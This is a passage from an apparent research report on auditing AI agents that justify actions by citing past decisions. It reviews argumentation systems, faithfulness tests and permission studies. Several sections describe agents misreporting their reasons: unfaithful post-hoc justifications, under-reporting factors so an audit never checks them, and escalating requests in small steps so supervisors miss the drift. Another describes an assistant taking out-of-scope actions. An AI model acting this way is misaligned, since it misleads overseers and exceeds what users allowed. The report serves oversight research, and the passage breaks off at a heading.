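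These checks ensure that a rule is well formed, but not that it is true. Bowers and colleagues also acknowledge that two runs may translate the same request differently, so it matters that the user reads the formal rule. AI agents can now use the tool too, and an agent may apply its own proposals after reviewing them. That seems reasonable for drafting, but an agent under audit should have read-only access to the case base and the factor list.

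Other designs use the solver differently. De Angelis (2025) describes a pipeline in which a neural network extracts facts from legal case descriptions and a symbolic learner derives readable rules from decided examples. Galitsky's ValidArgLLM translates a language model's reasoning into formal logic so that a solver can test whether the conclusion follows.

### One model for each past case

AAM-CBR, short for argumentative agentic models for case-based reasoning, applies this division of labour to a record of decisions. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues wanted to run AA-CBR without first turning every past case into a list of factors. Their system needs a factor list only for the new case. Each past case remains ordinary text and has its own language-model agent, which performs two tasks:

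1. In the coverage test, it decides whether the new case's factors cover everything in the past case's description. If they don't, the past case is irrelevant, and the agent withdraws without revealing anything about it.
2. If the past case is relevant, the agent extracts its factors by picking out which of the new case's factors appear in the description.

AA-CBR then computes an outcome from the extracted lists. For N, the agents for K1 and K2 should both classify their cases as relevant and extract {a, b, x} and {a, x, y}. The system would then return the opposite of its default, as AA-CBR did.

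The design is vulnerable to an incomplete description of N. Suppose somebody leaves y, the health records, off N's list. The system then recommends approval whether or not K2's agent withdraws. The agent should withdraw, because its case involves health records and the list doesn't mention them. If it wrongly stays, it can extract only {a, x}, so K2 enters the computation as a refusal unrelated to health records, and K1 defeats it.

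Fungwacharakorn and colleagues tested AAM-CBR on invented credit card applications with ten possible factors, five for approval and five for rejection. They built 50 test sets, each with ten past cases and five new ones. The outcomes of the past cases were mostly random, and each new case had six to ten factors. An answer counted as correct if it matched what AA-CBR would return from perfect factor lists. For comparison, they put all the cases into a single prompt and asked for the likely outcome. The table shows the share of correct answers with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

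| Factors in the new case | AAM-CBR, default reject | Plain prompt, default reject | AAM-CBR, default approve | Plain prompt, default approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 9 | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

GPT-4o showed a similar pattern, with AAM-CBR rising from 0.24 to 0.98 when rejection was the default. The single-prompt method still performed poorly even with a more detailed prompt that explained AA-CBR's dispute trees. The models sometimes counted positive and negative factors despite instructions not to.

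The researchers conclude that symbolic reasoning becomes more important as the number of factors grows. That may be true, but the models' bias towards calling past cases relevant is a simpler explanation for much of the trend. A past case is relevant only if the new case has all its factors. If the new case has n factors, a random past case has a 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ chance of being relevant, which is about 6% for six factors, 25% for eight and 100% for ten. With six factors, most past cases are irrelevant and wrongly admitting one can overturn the default, whereas with ten the bias does no harm because every past case is relevant.

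The correct answer also becomes easier to guess as the number of factors grows. With six factors, a program that always returned the default would be right about 73% of the time, if relevant cases are split evenly between approvals and rejections. With ten factors, at least one relevant case with the non-default outcome almost always goes unanswered, so AA-CBR nearly always returns that outcome. A program that always returned the non-default outcome would score almost as well as AAM-CBR.

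This also explains the plain prompt's scores of 0.00 and 0.90 in the last row. With that prompt, the model seems to have recommended rejection nearly every time, whatever the default. That isn't obviously a bad recommendation for an applicant with all five strengths and all five weaknesses. The experiment measured agreement with AA-CBR, not good judgment about credit.

Extraction was unreliable too. When a past case was relevant, the models extracted its factors correctly about 80% of the time. This is worse than it sounds, because the researchers had kept only descriptions from which a model, using the same prompt, had already recovered exactly the intended factors. An organisation's own files would not have been filtered this way.

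Fungwacharakorn and colleagues point out that the coverage test in effect asks whether a case contains a factor missing from the list. The bias towards "relevant" is therefore a tendency to overlook such factors. An audit would be safer if a model labelled every listed factor in every case and a program compared the resulting lists. The coverage question would still be useful as a separate prompt for unlisted facts, as long as nobody treats a "yes" as proof that the list is complete.

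### Arguments with numerical strengths

AAM-CBR takes its attacks from past cases, whereas an argumentative language model writes and scores the arguments itself. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024), a model generates one argument for a claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it then writes an argument for and against each of those. The model also gives every argument a base score between 0 and 1. A fixed formula computes the claim's final strength from the resulting weighted graph of support and attack.

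The formula first combines the supporting arguments. If their strengths are s₁, s₂ and so on, their combined strength is S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…, and the attackers' combined strength A works the same way. If the claim has base score v, its final strength is:

- v + (1 − v)(S − A) if S is at least as large as A
- v − v(A − S) if A is larger

The system accepts a claim if its final strength is above 0.5. The calculation starts with arguments that have no supporters or attackers and works up to the claim.

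Suppose the claim is "approve this request", with a neutral base score of 0.5. Anonymisation supports it with strength 0.3 and a confidentiality agreement with 0.8, while an outside recipient attacks it with 0.5 and health records with 0.6. For N, the combined support is S = 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.86 and the combined attack is A = 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The final strength is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.53, a narrow approval. These scores are invented, and the table shows how the result changes with the agreement's score.

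| Score of the agreement | K1 | K2 | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.68, approve | 0.25, refuse | 0.53, approve |
| 0.7 | 0.65, approve | 0.25, refuse | 0.495, refuse |
| 0.2 | 0.47, refuse | 0.25, refuse | 0.32, refuse |

The first two rows both match the reviewer's decisions on K1 and K2 but give different results for N. The record contains no reason to prefer 0.8 to 0.7, so whoever sets the score determines the result for N.

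The graph does make such a choice visible, and a user can contest it. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, the system wrongly rejected a claim because the model had scored a fallacious argument at 0.9. Lowering that score to 0.5 reversed the verdict. Freedman and colleagues also proved that adding an argument that favours the claim, or raising its score, never weakens the claim, but it may have no effect. If one attacker already has strength 1, A is 1 whatever the other attackers' scores.

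Freedman and colleagues call the graph a faithful explanation because the verdict is calculated from it. This is a narrower sense of faithfulness than the one used elsewhere in this report. The graph shows how a score of 0.8 affected the verdict, but not why the model gave that score.

The method didn't improve accuracy much, if at all. On 500 medical claims, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time when asked directly and 83% with the best argumentative version, which used the model's own confidence in the claim as its base score. With a neutral base score of 0.5, accuracy was 74% to 76%, so part of the better result came from the model's confidence rather than its arguments. An audit should start from 0.5, or the agent's confidence will count as evidence for its own recommendation.

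Scores given to each argument separately may also follow inconsistent scales and handle repetition badly, as Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026) object in *ART*. In the second row of the table, for example, an agent could list the laboratory's promise of secrecy as a further argument with strength 0.7. This only restates the agreement, but it raises N's strength from 0.495 to 0.57 and changes the result from refusal to approval. Wadhwa and colleagues instead have a model compare each supporting argument with each attacking one, and adjust the scores according to which side wins. Comparing two arguments is probably easier than scoring one alone, but the ranking still comes from a model, whereas K1 and K2 provide rankings that the reviewer made.

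### Contesting a general rule

Argumentative language models build a new graph for each claim, so correcting one verdict doesn't prevent the same mistake next time. ArgEval, described in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026), makes corrections last by using the same general graphs across cases. A language model reads policy documents, lists the available decisions and builds a graph for each. Every argument below the decision itself has a condition on facts such as a patient's age or the location of a tumour. For a particular case, the model extracts the facts that the conditions mention. A program then removes the arguments whose conditions fail, along with any arguments that depend on them, and computes the strength of what remains.

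A user can correct the facts of a single case, or contest the general graph by changing a score, an argument or a condition. A change to the general graph affects every later case that meets the condition.

Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They invented 360 patients by combining five patient characteristics. For each patient, an algorithm reviewed by an oncologist labelled nine treatments as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended. The best version of ArgEval matched 88.2% of the labels, compared with 86.3% when the same model scored the treatments directly. But the results varied widely with the settings, and one version built with another model matched only 44%. An error in a general graph affects every patient the graph applies to.

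The researchers then took a version with an 80% match rate and corrected its recommendations for one patient by adjusting the scores of arguments about a radiotherapy regimen and clarifying the descriptions of two facts relevant to surgery. The match rate across all patients rose to 87.8%. One correction can therefore help in many cases, but the conditions here were favourable. The researchers knew the right answers for the patient they chose, and the labels followed rules, so fixing one case could fix similar ones.

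A mistaken correction would spread just as far, as the last row of the data-sharing table shows. A reviewer who thought that agreements offered little protection might lower the agreements' score to 0.2, and the general graph would then reject K1, which the reviewer had approved. An organisation that uses such a graph should therefore rerun it on every decided case after each change. If a past outcome changes, somebody has to withdraw either the correction or the old decision.

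### Checking the graph

When a language model builds an argument graph, developers usually have another language model check it. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, compared this with checking by an ordinary program. They took human-drawn argument graphs of 112 short texts, made 404 copies, and planted one error in each copy. Each error was a missing field, a duplicate identifier, a reference to something that didn't exist, or a set of arguments that supported each other in a circle.

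Gemini 3.7 Flash found nearly all of them, and at least 96% of each type. But it also wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and for about 6% of the correct graphs its verdict changed when the researchers repeated the same request. The program made no errors of either kind and took about a millisecond, compared with almost three seconds for the model. The graphs had at most ten nodes, so the model might do worse on a large case base.

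A third result is more useful for designing an audit. When a model generated graphs itself, it never broke the rules for fields with a fixed list of permitted values. But the name of the argument scheme was a free-text field, and in 24 of the 112 graphs the model entered something that wasn't a scheme. The program couldn't detect these errors because it had no list of valid names. An agent should therefore choose its cited case and its reason from fixed lists, and add any prose separately.

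Bąba and Chudziak propose running exact checks on every graph, then a solver. A language model would handle only the questions that neither can answer, such as whether the graph matches the text, and people would decide what remains in doubt. Bąba and Chudziak have tested the exact checks but not yet the solver.

Designers must also decide whether the solver's result is final. In LLM-ASPIC+, which Fang and colleagues presented in 2025, a language model extracts rules and preferences from the text. An ASPIC+ solver then resolves the conflicts and computes the grounded extension, and the language model uses this extension to give the final answer. According to Han and colleagues, the solver guides the decision but doesn't make it.

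Han and colleagues' own experiments suggest that this last step can lose information. In one, models predicted the outcomes of debates, court cases and similar disputes. A formula that computed the answer from a weighted graph was right 78.4% of the time, compared with 75.1% for a language model that chose the answer after receiving the same graph and scores. But the arguments added little, since a model built to choose between fixed answers scored 77.0% without any graph. The original argumentative method scored 64.6%, below the 74.4% for a direct prompt.

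In another experiment, the solver worked out which of several conflicting web pages to accept, and a language model gave the final answer. On one fact-checking dataset, the model was right 78.2% of the time without the solver's result and 76.7% with it. Accuracy rose to 80.3% only when the model's input also included how credible each page was. On questions about the world, there may be good reason for a model's answer to differ from the solver's. But the question of whether K1 and K2 settle N has an exact answer, so an audit should report the solver's result unchanged.

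### An audit procedure for N

We can combine these parts into an audit. We built the procedure below for the data-sharing example, and nobody has deployed it or tested it as a whole.

The agent submits its recommendation, the factors it lists for N, the case it cites and the factors that form its reason. The organisation has already fixed the factor list and the side each factor favours, and it doesn't let the agent edit the record.

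1. **Extract the factors independently.** Two different models label N from the original request, the contract and the data files, without seeing the agent's account. A program compares all three lists and finds the disagreements that could change the outcome, and a person settles those. For N, that means checking b and y.
2. **Search the whole case base.** A program checks the record for contradictions and returns any it finds to the reviewer before going further. It then compares N with every past case, including those the agent didn't cite, and retrieves both K1 and K2.
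3. **Apply the result model and the reason model.** The program determines whether either outcome is forced and whether the agent's reason is consistent with earlier decisions.
4. **Generate attacks.** The program fills in the argument schemes with every case and factor on record, and computes the grounded extension. A language model may add objections from the files if it quotes the passage it relies on, and the program checks the quotation. If an objection concerns an unlisted fact, such as the insurer's purchase, it goes to the reviewer.
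5. **Report.** The program fills in a fixed template with the result, the past decisions behind it and the objections that remain unanswered.

The audit can reach five results. It goes through them in the order of the table and reports the first that applies.

| Report | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misdescribed | The agent's factors for the new or cited case are wrong, and the error changes what the record permits. | The agent leaves the health records out of N. |
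| In conflict with a past decision | Deciding as recommended, for the stated reason, would contradict a ranking on record. | The agent recommends approving N because the data are anonymised, which K2 rules out. |
| Forced | Only the recommended outcome is consistent with the record. | The agent recommends approving {a, b, e, x}. |
| Permitted only for a given reason | Either outcome is possible and the stated reason is acceptable, but the record rules out another reason for one of the outcomes. | The agent recommends approving N because of the agreement. |
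| No relevant case | Either outcome is possible, and the record rules out no reason for either. | The agent cites K1 to support approving {e, x}. |

A request can have "no relevant case" here even when it shares a feature with a past case. HYPO would retrieve K1 for the request {e, x} because both have an outside recipient. But the reviewer approved K1 because of an agreement, and this request has none.

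A report that an outcome is "forced" should also state which model produced that result. If only the reason model forces the outcome, as with {b, x}, the result depends on whether the record gives the reviewer's true reason for K1.

K1 and K2 leave 20 combinations of factors open. The record limits the acceptable reasons in 8 of these but not in the other 12. The reviewer would still have to decide all 20 kinds of request.

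The agent's original justification for N, which mentioned only a, b and x, would be reported as "misdescribed". If the agent added the health records and gave the confidentiality agreement as its reason, the report would be "permitted only for a given reason". It would include the new ranking that approval requires and a warning that citing the agreement alone would also settle the request for patients' names. The agent would have to wait for the reviewer's decision before sharing anything.

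The attacks in step 4 don't affect which of the five reports N receives, but they can reveal a missing factor and send the request back to step 1. Steps 2 and 3 are exact, so they pass any extraction error into the report, much as AAM-CBR's false positives corrupted a correct calculation. An organisation could test for this with Bąba and Chudziak's method, by planting one error in each of many correctly labelled requests and counting the wrong reports. False reports of "forced" would matter most, because a busy reviewer is least likely to recheck those requests.

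## Testing whether the stated analogy drove the decision

An agent could pass the whole audit with a justification it wrote after settling on an answer. Suppose two agents recommend approving N and both cite the confidentiality agreement as their reason. One recommends approval only when there is an agreement, while the other recommends it whenever sharing the data would complete its task. If their submissions are identical, the audit gives both the same report.

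Both justifications are sound, since their facts are right and the record permits approval for the stated reason, but only the first is faithful to how its agent decided. Soundness is enough for N itself, but the difference matters once the agents work unsupervised, because the second agent will share health records without an agreement as soon as a task requires it.

A justification can also be faithful but unsound. If an agent truthfully gives anonymisation as its reason for approving N, the audit rejects that reason and the reviewer learns what to correct. Such a justification is arguably less dangerous than a sound one that conceals how the agent decides.

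### A defence for either outcome

A program can build a good argument for a decision without information about how the decision was made. *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* (Prakken and Ratsma, 2022) describes such a program for machine-learning classifiers whose workings outsiders can't inspect. The program treats the classifier's training examples as precedents. Given an output, it cites a past case with the same outcome and as few relevant differences as possible. It then defends the citation against objections that point out differences or cite counterexamples, and the exchange shows which assumptions would make the output follow from past cases.

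Prakken and Ratsma don't claim that this explains how the classifier decided. Their program has no access to the classifier's internal workings, so its argument may have nothing in common with the real process. They also proved that the program can win the exchange for any output if it has a reply to every objection and some past case with the same outcome shares a factor favouring that outcome. It could therefore defend approving N by citing K1, or refusing N by citing K2.

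To defend approval, the program has to deal with the fact that K1 had no health records. It can downplay a difference only by pointing to another factor that one case has and the other lacks. K1 and N have no other difference, so the program must give an empty reply, which simply assumes that the health records don't matter. The defence of refusal needs the same kind of reply about the agreement. Among 1,500 test cases about mushrooms, telephone customers and university admissions, Prakken and Ratsma found only one in which every suitable precedent needed an empty reply, so a reviewer should treat such a reply as a warning.

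An argument without gaps is still weak evidence that the output is right. In the full admissions data, the program found a precedent with no relevant differences for 95% of a classifier's correct predictions and 69% of its incorrect ones. In the telephone customer data, the figures were 97% and 94%.

### Swapping the cited authority

One way to test whether a citation affected a decision is to change the citation and see whether the decision changes. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) did this with seven open-weight models in *Cited but Not Consulted*. They told each model to reason step by step, name the legal authority it relied on, and give a verdict.

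In cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the model had to decide whether a state had violated a particular article of the European Convention on Human Rights. The researchers then asked about a different article without changing the facts. In their example, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent. A model that applies the article should find a violation of Article 8, which protects private life, but probably not of Article 3, which prohibits torture.

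The table gives the range across models. The last column covers only cases in which the two questions have different correct answers.

| Material | What the researchers swapped | Verdict changed | Verdict changed when the correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | Convention article | 31.0–58.6% | 21.4–53.3% |
| US Supreme Court opinions | subject area, such as criminal procedure | 30.0–76.7% | 33.3–66.7% |
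| Confidentiality agreements (ContractNLI) | contractual obligation | 43.3–50.0% | 50.0–66.7% |
| US court excerpts (CaseHOLD) | name of the cited precedent | 0.0–21.7% | not tested |

The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their outputs, far more often than they changed their verdicts. But an unchanged verdict isn't always a mistake, because a state may have violated both articles or neither, in which case a model that applies each article correctly will give the same verdict twice. Sadhu and colleagues therefore added the comparison in the last column, where a model that made no mistakes would change its verdict every time.

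Mistakes lower the rate of changed verdicts even if a model uses the authority. Suppose a model answers each question correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent. Its verdict changes if both answers are right or both are wrong, so the expected rate is p² + (1 − p)², or 68% for a model that is right 80% of the time. Qwen3-8B was right in 88.9% of the human rights cases it answered. If it were equally accurate in the restricted sample, we would expect a rate of about 80%, but it changed only 48.1% of its verdicts. Ordinary error doesn't seem to explain that gap. On the contracts, its accuracy of 76.7% implies a rate of about 64%, which is close to the observed 66.7%.

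The low rates on CaseHOLD may also be harmless. The model had to choose which of five holdings fitted an excerpt, and the researchers changed only the precedent's name, to "Doe v. Roe". The rest of the excerpt may have been enough to identify the holding. Besides, an analogy should depend on what the earlier court decided, not on the name of the case.

The researchers also measured how easily verdicts change for other reasons. Rewording the question changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts in the human rights cases. Replacing the article with a placeholder that had no legal standing changed 10.0% to 51.7%, and for two models it changed more verdicts than the real swap did. Sadhu and colleagues therefore leave open how much of the effect comes from the authority itself. But the placeholder is a doubtful measure of instability. A state can't violate an article that doesn't exist, so a careful model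 should withdraw every finding of a violation. Violations made up half the sample, so a rate near 50% could mean that a model was paying close attention to the article.

The samples are small, with 30 cases per model in each main comparison and at most 12 in the restricted contract sample. Qwen3-8B's rate of 33.3% in the human rights cases has a 95% confidence interval of 14.8% to 51.9%. Six of the models have between 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the largest, Llama-3.3-70B, was run on only two of the four tests. The study is good evidence that a model can name an authority without depending on it, but we can't use it to estimate how often current agents do so.

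Repeatedly mentioning the authority is no better a sign that it drove the verdict. Sadhu and colleagues used each model's activations to estimate when it had settled on a verdict, then checked whether it named the authority again after that point. On the Supreme Court opinions, Qwen3-14B named it again in every case but changed the fewest verdicts when the authority was swapped (30.0%). Llama-3.3-70B named it again in only 10% of cases but changed the most verdicts (76.7%).

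A tester could use a similar swap to find out whether the agent relied on K1, giving it a copy of the record in which the reviewer refused K1. N has everything that counted against K1, plus health records, so the altered record forces refusal of N. An agent that still recommends approval is not following the record. Removing K1 altogether is a weaker test, because the remaining record still permits approval of N.

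### Changing one factor at a time

The tester can also change the request and keep the record the same. If the agent recommends approving N because of the agreement alone, that reason implies an answer for several variants of the request.

| Change to N | Implied recommendation | What a different answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| remove the agreement | refuse | the agent didn't need the agreement |
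| remove the anonymisation | approve | anonymisation was part of the reason |
| remove the health records | approve | the agent isn't following K1 |
| change only the requester's name | approve | something outside the factor list matters |

In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested language models on Chinese criminal cases, altering the cases in some ways that should change the answer and in others that shouldn't. Changing the defendant's intent or the severity of the harm can make a different statute apply, while adding an emotional plea or a reference to an irrelevant statute should make no difference.

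GPT-5.2 scored 74% on changing its answer when it should, but only 6% on keeping it when it should. The researchers built a system in which language models extract facts and propose statutes, and a solver checks whether each statute's conditions hold. With GPT-5.2 as its language model, that system scored 84% on the first measure and 26% on the second.

The 6% comes from edits designed to mislead, so everyday rewording would probably affect the model less. But it casts doubt on the 74%, and neither score means much alone. The paper's basic definition counts any change of answer as a success on the edits that should matter, so a model that changed its answer after every edit would score 100% on them.

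Chen and colleagues covered statutes but not case law. For an agent that cites precedents, the result model can supply the correct answers by identifying edits that turn a forced approval into a forced refusal.

Testing one factor at a time can miss factors that substitute for each other. Suppose the agent approves {a, b, x} as long as the data are anonymised or there is an agreement. Removing either one alone doesn't change the decision, so both look irrelevant, although removing both would lead to a refusal. A tester can try all 32 combinations of five factors, but CATO's 26 factors have about 67 million.

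### Which factors should an auditor test?

An auditor who can't test every factor might concentrate on those the agent says were important. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* that this gives a model an incentive to leave factors out of its explanation.

In this setup, a model reports how strongly each factor influenced its answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The auditor picks a factor, replaces it several times, and records the share of replacements that change the answer. The model's penalty is the squared difference between that share and the influence it reported. If the true influence is d, the reported influence is p and the auditor makes n replacements, the expected penalty for an audited factor is (p − d)² + d(1 − d)/n.

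The last term is there because a few replacements give only a rough estimate. If a factor changes the answer half the time, the share of three replacements that change it can never be exactly one half. A truthful report therefore gets an average penalty of 0.083, while a report of zero gets 0.333 if the auditor checks it. But when the chance of an audit is proportional to the reported influence, the auditor never checks a report of zero, so that report gets no penalty.

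To remedy this, the researchers reserve part of the audit budget for factors chosen without regard to the report. They simulated an agent that always picks the report with the best expected score. When audits followed the report, the agent reported zero instead of the true influence for 36.9% of factors. It was always truthful when audits ignored the report, and truthful about 98% of the time with a 10% reserve.

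A reserve of 10% isn't always enough. Suppose two factors each change the answer half the time and the auditor checks one factor per case. With three replacements, the researchers' formulas imply that reporting two zeros beats telling the truth unless the reserve exceeds 25%. With ten replacements, the threshold falls to about 9%. An organisation that wants a small reserve therefore has to test each chosen factor with more replacements.

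Current models don't reliably work out this strategy on their own. When Zhang and colleagues showed five commercial models the expected payoff of each possible report, the models nearly always chose the report with the highest expected payoff. The effect was much weaker when the models saw only a description of the audit rule. The risk would grow if an organisation used audit scores to train its agents, since the agents could learn the strategy without anyone explaining it.

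In the data-sharing example, an auditor who tests only the agreement may confirm that it matters but never discover that the requester's seniority matters too. The auditor should therefore also test factors that the agent didn't mention, including features outside the organisation's list.

### Explanations that help predict decisions

Although models can cite authorities that don't affect their verdicts, their explanations still carry useful information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar question. A reviewer needs to make similar predictions before letting an agent work unsupervised.

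A model might, for example, judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Another language model then predicts the first model's answer for a patient who differs in one or two respects, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. If the accuracy of these predictions is A₀ without explanations and A₁ with them, the score is (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀), the share of the possible improvement that the explanations produce. An increase from 70% to 80% gives a score of 33%.

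Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Any plausible explanation could provide some of this benefit, so the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The score for the GPT-5 family fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the other families had smaller drops. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that other models lack, but that most of the predictive value doesn't depend on it.

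Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

These results are compatible with those of Sadhu and colleagues, whose models named the authority in nearly every case because the instructions required it. The name alone could therefore hardly help anyone predict a verdict. An explanation that describes how the model used a patient's age or symptoms gives an observer more information. Mayne and colleagues caution that their scores are averages and that the models had no clear incentive to mislead. An agent seeking approval for a task may have such an incentive.

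An organisation could run the same test on its own agent. One group of reviewers would read past requests along with the agent's recommendations and justifications, while another group would see only the requests and recommendations. Both groups would then predict the agent's recommendations on new requests. If they did equally well, the justifications would be of little use for deciding how far to trust the agent.

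### Checking decisions without reading reasons

Some tests don't use the agent's reasons at all. One applies the result model's a fortiori principle to the agent's own decisions. In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) turned this principle into a measure called the consistency percentage, which is the share of decisions in a record that are consistent with the others. A decision is inconsistent if, under the result model, another decision in the record would force the opposite outcome.

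Suppose an agent has made these six decisions.

| Decision | Factors | Outcome | Conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {a, b, x} | approve | none |
| 2 | {a, b, e, x} | approve | none |
| 3 | {a, x, y} | refuse | 6 |
| 4 | {x} | refuse | 6 |
| 5 | {a, x} | refuse | 6 |
| 6 | {x, y} | approve | 3, 4, 5 |

Decision 6 approved a request with nothing in its favour and both con factors against it. It would therefore force approval of every other request in the table, including the three that the agent refused. Only decisions 1 and 2 are consistent, so the score is two out of six, or 33%. Without decision 6, the score would be 100%.

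A single odd decision can thus produce a low percentage. It helps to report how many decisions must be removed to make the record consistent, as Prakken and Ratsma did. In the full data on telephone customers, only 48% of cases were consistent, but removing about 11% of the cases eliminated every conflict.

A high consistency percentage doesn't show that the agent decides well or reports its reasons faithfully. For example, an agent that refuses everything is perfectly consistent, whatever precedents it cites. The measure also assumes that each factor favours the same side in every case, so it can count a sensible exception as a conflict.

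Van Woerkom and colleagues applied the measure to data connected with COMPAS, an American program that estimates the risk that defendants will reoffend. They first labelled 5,873 people by whether they had reoffended within two years, and found only 8% of the cases consistent. Much of the conflict came from outliers, such as a 23-year-old man with 11 previous offences who did not reoffend and a 49-year-old woman with no previous offences who did. Nobody had decided these outcomes, so there was no reason for them to follow precedent. When they kept only age and previous offences and relabelled the cases with a simple risk rule, consistency rose to 100%.

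*A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) examined the program's own outputs. Its risk scores were between 0% and 14% consistent, depending on how the researchers represented the scores and ordered the features. The program reportedly computes at least one of its scores as a weighted sum, which should respect the principle, so consistency was probably low because the public data lack some of the program's inputs, such as drug problems and education. When the researchers compared its recommended levels of supervision with its risk scores, which the data do include, consistency reached 100% in the best case. They also found errors in the public data's conversion of raw scores to a ten-point scale.

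A reviewer who finds a record like the six decisions above should therefore check whether the list is missing a factor before blaming the agent. In decision 6, for example, a patient might have asked the organisation to send their health records to a new doctor. The request would then have no pro factors only because the list doesn't include the patient's consent.

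## Chains of approvals and selective citation

Once the reviewer decides N, the decision goes on the record with K1 and K2, and the agent can cite it to support the next request. So besides checking each comparison, an organisation needs to know how each approval changes what the agent can justify later.

### What a new approval adds

An approval adds no new constraint to the result model if an earlier approval already forces it. For example, K1 forces approval of {a, b, e, x}, so K1 already binds every request that approving {a, b, e, x} could bind. This follows because the relation "at least as strong as" is transitive. If K forces approval of F, and F would force approval of H, then K⁺ ⊆ F⁺ ⊆ H⁺ and H⁻ ⊆ F⁻ ⊆ K⁻, so K forces approval of H directly.

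Van Woerkom and colleagues call a case that sets a new precedent a landmark. In the COMPAS data, they found that relatively few landmarks forced the outcomes of almost all the other cases. A reviewer with limited time should check the landmarks first.

N would be a landmark, since the record does not determine its outcome. Approving it would force approval of all four combinations that contain a, b and y. An opponent could no longer use the health records to distinguish any of those requests from an approved case. In the reason model, the effect depends on the stated reason. Approving N because of a and b together would reduce the open combinations from 20 to 16, and approving it because of b alone would reduce them to 12.

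In the reason model, even a forced approval can add a constraint if somebody records a new reason for it. Suppose the reviewer approves {a, b, e, x}, as K1 requires, but records revocable access (e) as the reason. This ranks e above x, so the reviewer must now also approve {e, x}, a request for identifiable data from an outsider who has signed nothing. Canavotto's work implies that a new decision adds no ranking if an earlier decision with the same outcome faced all the same opposing factors and its reason is contained in the new decision's reason. A checker can meet this condition by copying the reason from the decision that forced the approval.

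AA-CBR lacks this stability, as Paulino-Passos and Toni proved.

### How small steps add up

A checker can apply a loose standard or a strict one. Under the loose standard, the agent may act if no past decision rules the action out. Under the strict standard, the agent may act alone only if past decisions require approval.

Suppose again that 20 outsiders saw the data in K1. The agent asks to share similar data with 22. No recorded refusal forbids this, so the loose checker approves the request and adds it to the record. If every later request raises the number by another 10%, the fiftieth request will be to share data with about 2,350 outsiders.

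The loose checker would have accepted 2,350 at the start, because nothing on record forbids that either. The small steps matter because a supervisor reading the log sees each request next to an almost identical approval, and might never notice a change they would have rejected in a single request. The last approval then forces approval of every similar request with a smaller number.

The strict checker would send the request for 22 outsiders to the reviewer. However long it ran, every request it accepted would be at least as strong as one that a reviewer had approved. This would no longer hold if somebody added a tolerance, such as treating numbers within 10% as equal. "About the same as" isn't transitive, so the checker would accept 22 because 20 had been approved, then 24 because 22 had been accepted.

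The strict standard doesn't stop the reviewer from approving fifty requests in a row. It would help to show the reviewer each new request beside K1, where the series began, as well as beside the latest approval.

### What people approve when an agent asks

There is some evidence that people often approve an agent's requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day. The assistant took 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

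One group decided on every action. For a second group, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest to them, including all seven out-of-scope ones. Members of the third group wrote their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Design | Out-of-scope actions blocked | Approval rate when asked about them |
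|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model refers some actions | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Person writes rules | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest out-of-scope actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. The assistant carried out 148 out-of-scope actions in this group. Users approved 133 of them at the time, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants reported high control in all three groups.

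After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the first group was statistically reliable. The approval rates are also hard to compare, because people in the third group saw a prompt only where they had chosen "ask". Yan therefore doesn't conclude that writing rules made people more lenient. Some approvals were also reasonable. All 31 people in the third group who were asked whether the assistant could call the airport to confirm a flight agreed, and few would regret that. But other approvals went against what people had said they wanted. In 56 cases, a participant had said beforehand that the assistant should never take an action, then chose an "ask" rule that covered it. When prompted, they approved the action in 24 of those cases.

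The study suggests that an organisation shouldn't turn every click on "approve" into a precedent, although it simulated a single day with no real consequences and its assistant didn't cite precedents. Yan proposes that software could detect repeated approvals, such as messages to the same recipient, and suggest a narrow rule for the user to confirm. The confirmation matters because permission to act once is different from permission to cite the decision later. By default, an approval could cover only the one action unless the reviewer deliberately allows it to be cited.

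### Citing only the helpful decisions

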